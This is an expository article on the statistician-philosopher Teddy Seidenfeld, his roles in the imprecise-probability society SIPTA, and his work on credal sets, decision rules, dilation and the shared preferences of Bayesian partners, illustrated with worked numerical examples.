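# Teddy Seidenfeld and the imprecise-probability research community

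## Imprecise probability and Seidenfeld's offices in its society

Teddy Seidenfeld is a philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on the foundations of probability, statistics and decision making. Much of his work concerns imprecise probability, which covers models of uncertainty that do not require one exact probability for each event. He helped found the field's learned society, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA), and was its president from 2009 to 2013.

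Bayesianism, the dominant theory of rational belief, requires exact numbers. A Bayesian agent has a single probability for every event she considers, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Such a number is easy to give for a well-tested coin, but the evidence about whether an untried drug works may not favour any particular number, and two experts who have read the same reports may give very different ones. SIPTA writes on its page *The Society* that imprecise models are for inference from scarce, vague or conflicting information, and for decisions in which the agent's preferences may leave some options unranked.

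### From one probability to a set

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied probability to prices. In his scheme, an agent names one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if some event F happens, and that price is her probability for F. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, presents the imprecise theory as a modest extension of this scheme. C. A. B. Smith proposed the extension in 1961, and Peter Williams did so independently in the 1970s. It has the agent name two prices. If she will pay up to 25 cents for the ticket and sell it for 75 cents or more, her lower probability for F is 0.25 and her upper probability is 0.75. Between the two prices, she need not trade. Selling a ticket on F for 75 cents has the same net result as buying a ticket on not-F for 25 cents, so in general the upper probability of F equals 1 minus the lower probability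 of not-F.

A credal set expresses the same kind of opinion in another way. It is a set of probability functions that together represent one agent's uncertainty, and the lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest values that its members give to that event. (If the set leaves out its end points, they are the limits of those values.)

A credal set can hold more information than its lower and upper probabilities do. Wheeler's example is a soup can that may land upright, on its side or upside down. He constructs two credal sets that agree on the lower and upper probability of each outcome but differ in the expected values they allow for some gambles. A gamble is an uncertain reward, measured in units of utility, whose amount depends on the actual state of the world; a bet on an event is the simple case with rewards 1 and 0. One such gamble gains 1 if the can lands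 on its side and loses 1 if it lands upside down. Its highest expected value is 0.45 under one set and 0.35 under the other, so two agents with identical bounds on the three outcomes would still trade differently. For this reason the modern theory starts from gambles and treats the probabilities of events as a special case.

Wheeler, like many writers, also defines a credal set as convex, meaning that every weighted average of two members is itself a member. If 0.25 and 0.75 are in the set, 0.5 must be too. The philosopher Isaac Levi, Seidenfeld's doctoral adviser, insisted on this requirement, and Seidenfeld argued against it for more than thirty years.

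### Three rules for choosing

An agent with a credal set, rather than a single probability function, often cannot pick the option with the highest expected utility, because the ranking of the options changes from one function in the set to another. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six criteria for such cases. Three of them recur in Seidenfeld's work, and they lead to different choices in a small decision problem of his.

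The probability p of F lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The menu has three options: a bet that pays 1 if F, a bet that pays 1 if not-F, and a sure 0.4. Their expected utilities are p, 1 − p and 0.4. (Wheeler, who credits the problem to a 2004 paper by Seidenfeld, uses bounds of 0.3 and 0.7. The verdicts are the same.)

E-admissibility, Levi's rule, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the credal set. The bet on F has the highest expected utility when p is at least 0.5, and the bet on not-F when p is at most 0.5, so the rule permits both. It rejects the sure 0.4 because, whatever p is, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5.

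Maximality permits an option unless a single rival has higher expected utility under every member of the set. It permits the sure 0.4 here because the bet on F is worth only 0.25 at p = 0.25, and the bet on not-F is worth only 0.25 at p = 0.75. It also permits each bet, because neither the other bet nor the sure 0.4 is better at every p in the set.

Gamma-maximin selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Each bet's expected utility can be as low as 0.25, while the sure amount always gives 0.4, so the rule selects the sure amount, the only option that E-admissibility rules out.

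A cautious agent will defend taking the 0.4 because it is guaranteed, but under Levi's rule she should not choose it, since it is not best under any probability she takes seriously. The available options also matter. If she may toss a fair coin to decide between the two bets, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever p is, so maximality also rejects the sure amount and Gamma-maximin switches to the coin toss. Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues (2003) showed that even when such mixtures are added, maximality and E-admissibility can still differ if the credal set lacks some of its boundary points.

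### Kyburg, Levi and Carnegie Mellon

Seidenfeld learned about probability intervals as an undergraduate at the University of Rochester from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, one of the people who had introduced them. Kyburg's *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961) set out an interval-valued theory of probability. In 1970 Seidenfeld began graduate work at Columbia University, where Levi had just joined the faculty and was developing a theory of sets of probability functions, which he called indeterminate probability. In a long interview that opens *Reflections on the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 2022 volume in his honour edited by Augustin, Cozman and Wheeler, Seidenfeld says that Kyburg approached the subject through formal inference and Levi through decision making. He says that after Kyburg's intervals he found Levi's sets "entirely natural", and that he did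 not yet see how far the two theories conflicted.

Seidenfeld's first assignment from Levi, which shaped much of his later work, was to extend a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good to interval-valued probabilities. Good had proved in three lines that an agent who maximises expected utility should wait for free evidence before making a final decision. Seidenfeld found simple statistical examples in which the result fails if the agent updates the whole set of probabilities by Bayes's rule and ranks options by their lowest expected utility. He could save a version of it in Kyburg's system, which handles evidence differently. About twenty years later, this line of thought led to his work on dilation, in which every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities for an event.

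Seidenfeld defended a thesis on the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1975, then taught at the University of Pittsburgh and at Washington University in St Louis. He came to Carnegie Mellon in 1985 as one of the four senior founders of its philosophy department, and is now Herbert A. Simon University Professor of Philosophy and Statistics, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Teddy Seidenfeld*. His partnership with the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish began before he arrived there. Kadane gave a graduate seminar on de Finetti's *Theory of Probability* in 1979, and by about the fourth week only the three of them were still coming. In 2020 they were still meeting almost every week.

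### The society and its conference

Until the late 1990s, people in economics, statistics, reliability, psychology, medicine and several other fields worked on imprecision separately, and SIPTA describes the resulting research as fragmented. In 1996 Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the theory its standard form, and Gert de Cooman conceived an Imprecise Probabilities Project to bring the work together. The first International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities and Their Applications (ISIPTA) met in Ghent in 1999, and the success of the ISIPTA meetings encouraged the creation of SIPTA in February 2002.

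Seidenfeld sat on SIPTA's first five executive committees. The society's list shows that he often served with de Cooman, who later took up his ideas on choice.

| Term of the committee | Seidenfeld | De Cooman |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 – October 2006 | member | president |
| November 2006 – July 2009 | secretary | treasurer |
| July 2009 – July 2011 | president | at-large member |
| July 2011 – July 2013 | president | no office |
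| July 2013 – July 2015 | advisory member | at-large member |

Levi was an at-large member of the second committee, so he and his student Seidenfeld helped run the society together for almost three years. The advisory seat goes automatically to a former president who is not re-elected. Jasper De Bock, de Cooman's doctoral student and later co-author, joined the committee in July 2015, a few days after Seidenfeld's advisory term ended. De Bock was president from July 2019 to July 2025.

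The conference has met every odd year since 1999, and according to SIPTA's list of meetings, the 2005 conference was held at Carnegie Mellon. It took its present name that year, when "Theories and Applications" replaced "Their Applications". Augustin and colleagues count Seidenfeld among the leading forces behind the series and mention that he has chaired it. Reports on SIPTA's *Blog* list him as one of the scientific organisers of the 2013 meeting in Compiègne and as a member of the steering committee for the 2015 meeting in Pescara.

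### An answer to de Finetti

Many members of SIPTA build on the work of de Finetti, who had little faith in imprecise probability. Seidenfeld, then the society's president, and Paolo Vicig of the University of Trieste addressed this awkward fact at the 2011 meeting in Innsbruck. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) collects de Finetti's scattered remarks on the subject and replies to them.

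De Finetti thought of a probability as a quantity like any other in applied science, exact even when we measure it roughly. If we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can put bounds on its area, but the triangle still has a definite area. He also objected that intervals can widen when they are combined. If the probability that a doctor comes is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that he heals the patient if he comes is between 0.25 and 0.40, we can conclude only that the probability of both is between 0.20 and 0.38. Vicig and Seidenfeld concede this, adding that some newer tools lose less precision than others.

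They give more space to an example that de Finetti published with the American statistician L. J. Savage in 1962. An agent may buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them, priced at 1, 2 and so on up to 100 euros, each pay 100 euros if an event A occurs. The other hundred have the same prices and each pay 100 euros if A does not occur. An agent whose probability for A is exactly 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it. She spends 2,719 euros, for a net gain of 3,581 euros if A occurs and 981 if it does not. Another agent has a lower probability of 0.53 and an upper probability of 0.73. De Finetti and Savage have her buy only the tickets that look favourable individually, 53 on A and 27 against. Her net gain is 3,491 euros if A occurs and 891 if it does not, which is 90 euros less than the first agent's in either case.

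The missing 90 euros come from the twenty tickets she turned down. Those cost 910 euros together, and since ten of them are on A and ten against it, they pay 1,000 whatever happens. Vicig and Seidenfeld say the mistake is in the rule that de Finetti and Savage attribute to her. That rule compares each ticket separately with not buying, which is sound for an agent with one exact probability but not for an agent with a set of probabilities. No sensible rule for sets lets her choose a combination when another on offer pays more in every state, so she cannot stop at 80 tickets, and she is free to buy exactly what the precise agent buys. The reply resolves the example but leaves open which of the undominated combinations she should buy, and Vicig and Seidenfeld acknowledge that the members of SIPTA still disagree about this.

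The triangle needs a different answer, so they turn to Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probability. They illustrate it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which one third of the chips are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people offered a choice between 1,000 euros on red and 1,000 euros on black take red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize, most take "black or yellow". No single probability function makes both choices best, because preferring red implies that black has a probability below one third. Yellow must then have a probability above one third, which makes "red or yellow" the better bet.

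If the agent's interval for black is imprecise in Levi's sense, she is committed to settling on an exact number eventually, as de Finetti would require, and the usual pair of choices is a mistake. If the interval is indeterminate, she has no such commitment. Expected utility then rules out neither option in either problem, and she may choose the option whose lowest expected utility is higher. This is red in the first problem (one third against zero) and "black or yellow" in the second (two thirds against one third). The urn example shows that an interval can represent something other than an exact opinion that nobody has yet measured, but it does not refute de Finetti, who could call the common choices irrational.

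### The 2022 volume and the years since

The volume by Augustin and colleagues has thirteen chapters, including one by De Bock and de Cooman on a notion of independence that they trace to Seidenfeld. The preface includes a message that Levi sent a few days before his death, in which he recommends Seidenfeld's work and says he may not always agree with Seidenfeld. Thomas Augustin, a founder of SIPTA who took part in every ISIPTA from 1999 to 2025, has since died, and the society published his obituary in January 2026.

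In the interview, dated August 2020, Seidenfeld judges the society's progress over its first twenty years of conferences "impressive". He sees a growing and active membership, younger leaders with fresh ideas, and research in 2019 that had broadened and deepened the work presented in 1999. He most wants to see a wider range of applications, which he thinks depend on breakthroughs in statistical computing with imprecise probabilities. He expects to follow those breakthroughs as "an enthusiastic spectator". The society is still small. Dąbrowska (2025), in *Report on ISIPTA 2025*, puts it at roughly 150 members, after a rise of about ten per cent following that summer's meeting in Bielefeld. The proceedings edited by Destercke, Erreygers and colleagues (2025), *International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities*, include applied papers on gas–solid reactions and on conflicts of interest in medical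 meta-analysis, but theory fills most of the volume.

Seidenfeld has continued to contribute theory. In February 2023 he gave SIPTA's seventh online seminar, on probabilities that add up over finitely many exclusive events but need not over infinitely many. In *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, from ISIPTA 2023 in Oviedo, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) studied the conditions under which a change of opinion, with or without new evidence, narrows the bounds on an event's probability. This narrowing is the opposite of dilation.

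His paper for Bielefeld returns to the three decision rules. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask how an observer could discover an agent's credal set from her forecasts. They penalise each forecast with a scoring rule under which an agent with one exact probability minimises her expected penalty by reporting it. Suppose her set contains only two probabilities for F, 0.25 and 0.75. If she follows E-admissibility, the permitted forecasts are exactly 0.25 and 0.75, and the observer recovers the set. Under maximality, every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is permitted, so the observer cannot detect the gap. Gamma-maximin permits only one forecast, which is 0.5 if the penalty is the squared error. Of the three rules, only E-admissibility, which is Levi's, can reveal a set with such a gap, although Levi himself required credal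 sets to be convex.

Philosophers remain a visible minority in this community. From 2021 to 2024 their main link to it was Epistemic Utility for Imprecise Probabilities, a University of Bristol project led by Jason Konek and funded by the European Research Council. The project studied, among other things, how to score imprecise forecasts for accuracy. The stated aim of its closing conference, in December 2024, was to deepen ties between philosophers who use probabilistic models and SIPTA's researchers. Some of those ties have continued since the grant ended. Kevin Blackwell, a postdoctoral researcher on the project, had a paper at Bielefeld, as did the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Gregory Wheeler. Arthur Van Camp, another postdoc on the project, won a seat on the executive committee that SIPTA (2025) announced in July, alongside de Cooman and, as advisory member, De Bock.

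## Dilation: when every possible observation makes an opinion less precise

Work on dilation grew out of Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, which Levi had asked Seidenfeld to extend. An agent who decides before an experiment must choose the same option a whatever the result B, so her highest expected utility is the largest value of Σ P(B) × E(a | B), where E(a | B) is the expected utility of a given B. An agent who waits can choose the best option for each B, so each term of her sum is at least as large as the matching term for the agent who decides now.

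Seidenfeld's counterexamples for sets of probabilities delighted Levi, who told Good about them. Good responded in 1974 with a note, "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous", as Seidenfeld recalls in the volume by Augustin and colleagues. Seidenfeld later returned to the problem with Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, and Tim Herron, a graduate student in philosophy. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study.

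### A coin toss that widens an opinion

Take an event A and an experiment with several possible results. The experiment strictly dilates A if, for every result B,

lower P(A | B) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A | B).

So the agent knows in advance that her range for A will widen at both ends, whatever she observes. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) also uses a weaker definition, under which one end of the range can stay the same.

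A fair coin is enough to produce dilation. Let E be an event whose probability p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and let the coin be independent of E. Let A be the event that the coin lands heads if and only if E happens. A occurs if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E does not, so its probability is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. After the coin lands heads, A happens exactly when E does, so its probability is p, and after tails it is 1 − p. Either result therefore changes the probability of A from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

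Carnegie Mellon University's summary of this work compares the credal set to a panel of experts. In this example, the experts all agree about A before the toss and disagree widely after it, although they all saw the same toss.

### The price of not looking

Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if A happens. Before the toss, the ticket is worth 0.1 more than it costs under every member of her set. If she looks at the coin first and then applies Gamma-maximin, the ticket's lowest expected value is 0.1 whichever way the coin landed, so she refuses it and gains nothing. If she foresees this, she will pay any fee up to 0.1 to decide without seeing the coin.

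No probability in her credal set makes paying the better choice. The table gives the ticket's expected net gain for three values of p. In the last column, the agent looks at the coin and then makes the choice that maximizes expected gain for that value of p.

| p | P(A) after heads | P(A) after tails | Gain without looking | Gain with looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
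| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Good's theorem holds in every row, but it fails for the Gamma-maximin agent because she judges the ticket by its worst case after each result, which is p = 0.1 after heads and p = 0.9 after tails. No single probability function has both values of p.

Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, she may still buy the ticket after looking, because buying is best under some probabilities in her set and refusing is best under others. The rule therefore permits the loss without requiring it. She can avoid the loss by committing to a plan. Under every p, looking and then buying the ticket however the coin lands is worth 0.1, which is more than paying a fee to avoid looking is worth. So if she can choose among whole plans at the start, she would reject the fee even under Gamma-maximin.

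A decision problem can be described as a single choice among plans or as a series of separate choices. The description makes no difference for an agent with one exact probability, but it can matter a great deal for an agent with a set of probabilities, as Seidenfeld argued in a 1994 paper. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the philosopher Adam Elga's 2010 objection to imprecise decision models conflates the two descriptions.

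In "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld asked more generally when a rational agent would pay to avoid information. Dilation is only one answer. The teaching notes in SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022) discuss it alongside a two-person game in which both players prefer that the second player not learn something, because the first player would know that the second had learned it. This can happen even when all the probabilities are exact.

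Dilation need not do harm, either. Seidenfeld and his co-authors discuss the Monty Hall problem in "Learning and Total Evidence with Imprecise Probabilities" (2022). A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize. If the contestant has no idea how the host chooses when both other doors are empty, the probability that her own door is right goes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2, whichever door he opens. But switching cannot lower her chances, because that probability never exceeds 1/2.

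### Dependence of unknown direction

The 1993 theorems trace dilation to uncertainty about how two events are related. Under a single probability function, A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). They are positively dependent if P(A and B) is larger than the product and negatively dependent if it is smaller. In the coin example, A and heads are positively dependent when p is above 0.5, negatively dependent when p is below 0.5, and independent only at 0.5.

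Wasserman and Seidenfeld restate the main results for closed, convex sets of probabilities. If learning whether B happened dilates A, then A and B are independent under at least one member of the set. If the dilation is strict, A and B are negatively dependent under every member that gives A its lowest probability conditional on B, and positively dependent under every member that gives A its highest. Strict dilation therefore cannot occur for an agent who is sure of the direction of the dependence. It also cannot occur for an agent who is sure that A and B are independent, because learning whether B happened does not change her probabilities for A.

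A further theorem shows that the experiment must strictly dilate A if, for every result B, A and B are negatively dependent under at least one member that gives A its lowest probability before the experiment, and positively dependent under at least one that gives A its highest. In the coin example, every member gives A a probability of 0.5, which is therefore both the lowest and the highest, and the condition holds.

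Dilation is hard to avoid. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that if an agent has an imprecise probability, strictly between 0 and 1, for even one event, and can also consider suitable independent coin tosses, some event in the enlarged problem will dilate. Anyone who allows fair coins but rules out all dilation must therefore give up imprecise probabilities.

The two authors disagreed about how bad dilation is. They note that it violates the principle that an agent should refuse a gamble now if, after every possible result, she would refuse it even with some small fixed sum added. In the coin example, a ticket on A at a price of 0.5 is acceptable before the toss. After either result its lowest expected gain is −0.4, so she would refuse it even with 0.1 added. Wasserman found violations of this principle unacceptable, and the 1994 paper records that view as his alone. It also points out that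 Walley condemned violations of a closely related principle as incoherent but did not raise a similar objection to violations of this one.

#### Shape matters more than size

Some sets of probability functions that statisticians commonly use are prone to dilation. Robust Bayesians replace a single prior probability function with a neighbourhood of similar ones to check that their conclusions do not depend on the exact choice. One popular neighbourhood, the ε-contamination class, contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to a chosen function P and weight ε to any other probability function. When P is a continuous distribution on the real line, this class dilates some event, however small ε is.

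For instance, let A and B be independent under P with probability 0.5 each, and let ε be 0.1. Before the observation, the probability of A lies between 0.45 and 0.55. After observing either B or not-B, it lies between about 0.41 and 0.59, because the uncertain tenth of the probability may fall entirely on the part of the observed event inside A or entirely on the part outside it.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman looked for neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that never dilate an event. They required each neighbourhood to be closed and convex and to contain every rearrangement of each density in it. The only neighbourhoods of this kind that never dilate an event are the density ratio neighbourhoods, which consist of all densities whose highest value is at most a fixed number k times the lowest.

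Density ratio neighbourhoods are immune to dilation because the odds on A range from 1/k to k times the uniform odds, both before and after an observation. An observation can therefore shift the whole range up or down, but cannot lower its bottom end and raise its top end at the same time. This immunity does not depend on the size of the neighbourhood. It holds even when k is very large, whereas an ε-contamination class can dilate even when ε is tiny.

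Wasserman and Seidenfeld also found that ordinary statistical data cause less dilation than the general theorems might suggest. They divide the possible values of an unknown parameter into intervals and fix the prior probability of each interval, but not how that probability is spread within it. Observing an event that includes only part of an interval can then widen the range of probabilities for that interval to everything from 0 to 1. Their example of ordinary data is a single toss of a coin whose bias is the unknown parameter. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal intervals with equal prior probabilities, the toss dilates the probabilities of only the two middle intervals, and the affected region shrinks as the intervals get narrower. They concluded that robust Bayesians "should not worry" for the moment, but should not dismiss the phenomenon either. Nobody had yet measured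 how often dilation affects the events that a statistician cares about.

### Larger samples

In two papers with Herron, published in 1994 and 1997, Seidenfeld went on to examine how much dilation occurs. In many models of robust statistics, how much an observation dilates an event depends on how far the two are from being independent under key members of the set of probabilities.

The 1994 paper also shows that dilation can persist as data accumulate. Before the data arrive, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution has a probability of exactly 0.95 of covering the true mean, whatever the prior. But if the priors form an ε-contamination class, the lower probability of coverage given the data falls towards 0 as the sample grows. This happens because one prior in the class puts weight ε on a single value just outside the interval, where the data are still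 fairly likely. In a large sample, that value outweighs the rest of the prior, which is spread thinly. Slightly longer intervals, which shrink in proportion to √(log n / n) rather than 1/√n for a sample of size n, avoid the problem.

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman contrast dilation with a famous result of Bayesian statistics. Savage, and later David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, had proved that agents with different priors come to agree as they share more evidence, provided they initially agree on which events are possible. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen question whether dilation contrasts with this merging of opinions. They quote Seidenfeld, who wrote in 1995 that dilation is "the opposite phenomenon" to the familiar shrinking of sets of probabilities as agents share evidence.

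Dilation concerns one event, while merging concerns all events at once. Stewart and Nielsen's alternative, distention, occurs when every possible result increases the largest disagreement the members have about any event. The coin example has dilation but no distention. Before the toss, the members disagree most about E, by as much as 0.8. After the toss, they also disagree about A by as much as 0.8, but they don't disagree about any event by more than that. The criticism that dilation is not the opposite of merging seems right to me as a matter of definitions, since opposites should at least be measured on the same scale, but it does not affect the 1993 theorems, which are explicitly about single events.

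### The objection from known fair coins

Philosophers mostly know dilation from an argument by Roger White. In his 2010 example, someone who knows whether a claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which. You have no idea whether the claim is true. The coin lands with the claim showing, so you now know that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. If your probability for the claim was a wide range, your probability for heads must become the same range. White finds this absurd, because you knew that the coin was fair and seeing the writing seems to tell you nothing about how it landed. He prefers exact probabilities based on a principle of indifference.

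The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example, except that the agent learns A and asks about heads. James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, accepted the widening in his 2011 reply. He argued that two states of opinion can differ even when they have the same range. In the coin example, the function that gives A a probability of 0.9 after heads gives it 0.1 after tails, so the agent's opinion after heads differs from the opinion after tails.

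Pedersen and Wheeler think that both sides misdescribe the case. They credit Seidenfeld and Wasserman with the point that dilation requires evidence that doesn't rule out some interaction between the two events. This follows from the theorems, because nothing dilates if every member of the set makes the events independent. White's coin is independent of the claim, but the visible side is independent of heads only under members of the agent's credal set that give the claim probability 0.5. Anyone who insists that the writing is irrelevant is therefore assuming an independence that doesn't hold throughout the credal set.

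This explains how the model produces its answer, but White can reply that a model that treats the writing as relevant is bad, and no theorem about sets of probabilities can settle that. Pedersen and Wheeler also characterise dilation generally in terms of departures from independence, which would go beyond the 1993 results. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) dispute characterising conditions of this kind.

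Another defence is that a wider range does not always mean a loss of information. The statistician Constantinos Goutis suggested in his published comment on the 1994 paper that dilation reveals hidden uncertainty, since the agent had an exact probability for A but knew little about how A and B are related. In the coin example she even learns something definite from the toss, which is that A is true if and only if E is. In his chapter in the volume by Augustin and colleagues, Seamus Bradley examines what it means for an opinion to be informative and questions the usual view of dilation on that basis.

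### Other ways to update

Dilation also depends on how the agent updates. The theorems assume that she applies Bayes's rule to every member of her set. Kyburg's theory avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, but this conflicts with Bayesian updating. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what she wants to predict. But Gong and Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that changing the rule can still leave problems. Competing rules can give incompatible inferences, and problems such as dilation, contraction (the opposite of dilation) and sure loss can arise.

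Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, keeps imprecise probabilities but changes what it means for a rational agent to value evidence. He requires her to defer to the opinions she would have if she were better informed, rather than requiring that free evidence never lower expected utility. He shows that rational agents with imprecise probabilities do defer in this way.

The problem has since appeared in the logic of belief revision, which studies how an agent should change what she accepts when she learns something new. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) finds that conditioning violates two of the standard postulates, because an imprecise model can lose precision even when the new information is consistent with it. The paper relates this to dilation and leaves open whether to stop treating the postulates as always compelling or to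 conclude that conditioning is not a reasonable way to revise beliefs.

### Diagnostic tests

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's own example is a physician who tells you that you have a fatal disease with probability 1/2, and that after tomorrow's blood test your probability will range from 0 to 1, whatever the result. They asked, "Is it rational to pay a fee not to perform the test?" Obradović and Ziegler quote this passage in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) and argue that real tests can have the same defect.

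Clinical guidance tells doctors to start with a probability that the patient is ill and update it by Bayes's theorem, using the test's error rates. When those rates are uncertain, the medical literature recommends updating with every admissible pair of rates, which amounts to updating a whole credal set. Obradović and Ziegler prove that a test induces dilation exactly when sensitivity (the share of sick patients who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative) add up to 1 in at least one admissible pair but not in all of them. If they add up to 1, the test result is independent of the illness, so this is the 1993 independence condition in a clinical setting.

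Suppose a patient is ill with probability 0.3, and a test for the illness has a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. A positive result puts the probability of illness between 0.30 and about 0.77, and a negative result puts it between about 0.09 and 0.30. This is dilation only in the weaker sense, because a positive result cannot lower the probability and a negative one cannot raise it. It is much less alarming than the blood test. Even so, a doctor who judges treatments by their worst expected outcome never gains from such a test, and will decline it if it has any cost.

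Error rates often remain uncertain because researchers measure a new test against another imperfect test. Obradović and Ziegler re-examine an influential early study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which reported a sensitivity of 96.5 per cent measured against RT-PCR, the standard laboratory test. They find the data consistent with dilation. Their statistical procedure starts from the hypothesis that a test induces dilation and tests whether the data can rule it out, so this result does not prove that the scans induced dilation. But the early study had recommended CT as a primary means of detection in epidemic areas and contributed to the use of CT screening in some Dutch hospitals.

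## Incomplete preferences and groups that share them

When a credal set represents a panel of experts, the experts disagree about probabilities but value every outcome alike. In "On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers" (1989), Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish asked whether two people who disagree about both probabilities and values, as business partners usually do, could act together as a single Bayesian agent. They proved that this is possible only if one of the two decides everything. The result shaped their later theory of incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good.

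### Two partners and no compromise

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, restate the theorem. It has five premises:

1. Each partner is a Bayesian, with one probability function and one utility function. The value she puts on a prize does not depend on which event brings it.
2. The partners have different probabilities and, measured on the same scale, different utilities.
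3. There are at least two prizes that they rank in the same order.
4. Whenever both partners strictly prefer one option to another, so does the partnership. This is the Pareto condition.
5. The partnership is itself a Bayesian agent in the sense of the first premise.

The partnership's probabilities and utilities must therefore be the same as one partner's. A stronger Pareto condition also requires the partnership to adopt one partner's strict preference when the other is indifferent. No solution meets this condition, because the partner whose probabilities and utilities it shared would sometimes be indifferent where the other was not.

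For example, both partners might value the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1, but disagree about the value of a middling prize and the probability of an event E. Option A gives a half chance of "the middling prize if E, otherwise the worst" and a half chance of a lottery that yields the best prize with probability 0.17. Option B gives a half chance of "the best prize if E, otherwise the worst" and a half chance of the worst prize.

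| | Probability of E | Utility of middling prize | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Partner 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| Averaged agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.250 |

Both partners prefer A, but an agent who averages their probabilities and utilities prefers B. This example shows only why averaging fails. An agent with a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.7 would prefer A, by 0.26 to 0.25, but the theorem rules out that compromise and every other.

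Algebra shows why in this example. Let the partnership have probability p for E and utility u for the middling prize. Each partner thinks the middling prize is exactly as good as a bet that pays the best prize if E happens. If either side of this comparison improves by any amount, both partners prefer it, and the partnership must follow them. So the partnership must be indifferent too, which means that u = p and rules out the compromise with 0.5 and 0.7. Both partners would also be indifferent between A and B if the 0.17 in option A were 0.16, so by the same reasoning the partnership must satisfy pu + 0.16 = p. Substituting p for u gives p² − p + 0.16 = 0, and the only solutions are 0.2 and 0.8, the partners' own values.

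This happens in general because the Pareto condition makes the partnership's value for every act a weighted average of the partners' values, with the same weight w on the first partner for every act. Otherwise, there would be two acts that both partners ranked one way and the partnership did not. So p, u and the value of "the middling prize if E" are weighted averages, with weight w, of p₁ and p₂, u₁ and u₂, and p₁u₁ and p₂u₂ respectively. If the partnership is Bayesian, that last value must equal p times u. The two differ by w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(u₁ − u₂), which is zero only if the partners agree about E or about the prize, or if one of them has all the weight.

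The first premise may still allow a compromise. If the partners' values for acts get equal weight, the resulting agent can be described as having a probability of 0.5 for E and a utility for the middling prize of 0.68 if E happens and 0.32 if it does not. She respects every shared preference, but her utility for the prize depends on whether E happens, unlike either partner's. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, studied agents whose values may depend on the state and found that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive when those values can be identified.

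The theorem also assumes that the partnership has preferences over all acts of this artificial kind, including many that nobody will offer it. Partners who face only a few decisions may well find a pair of numbers that works for those decisions.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Levi applied his convexity requirement to an agent's utility functions as well as to her probability functions. He thought someone in doubt between two opinions should not rule out the compromises between them, since any of these might turn out to settle the doubt. For the two partners, this means allowing every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 with every utility from 0.2 to 0.8. These combinations include the averaged pair, under which B is better, so E-admissibility would let the partnership choose B although both partners prefer A. Levi answered the 1989 theorem in 1990 by restricting the Pareto condition.

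The example suggests why someone might want to. A's loss compared with B is the probability of E times the drop from the best prize to the middling one. Partner 1 thinks E unlikely and the drop large, so for him or her the loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Partner 2 thinks E likely and the drop small, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Both losses are smaller than the 0.17 that A offers in return, so both partners choose A, although each thinks the other's reason is mistaken. Economists call this spurious unanimity. Someone who averaged the partners' probabilities and averaged their values would put the loss at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and choose B.

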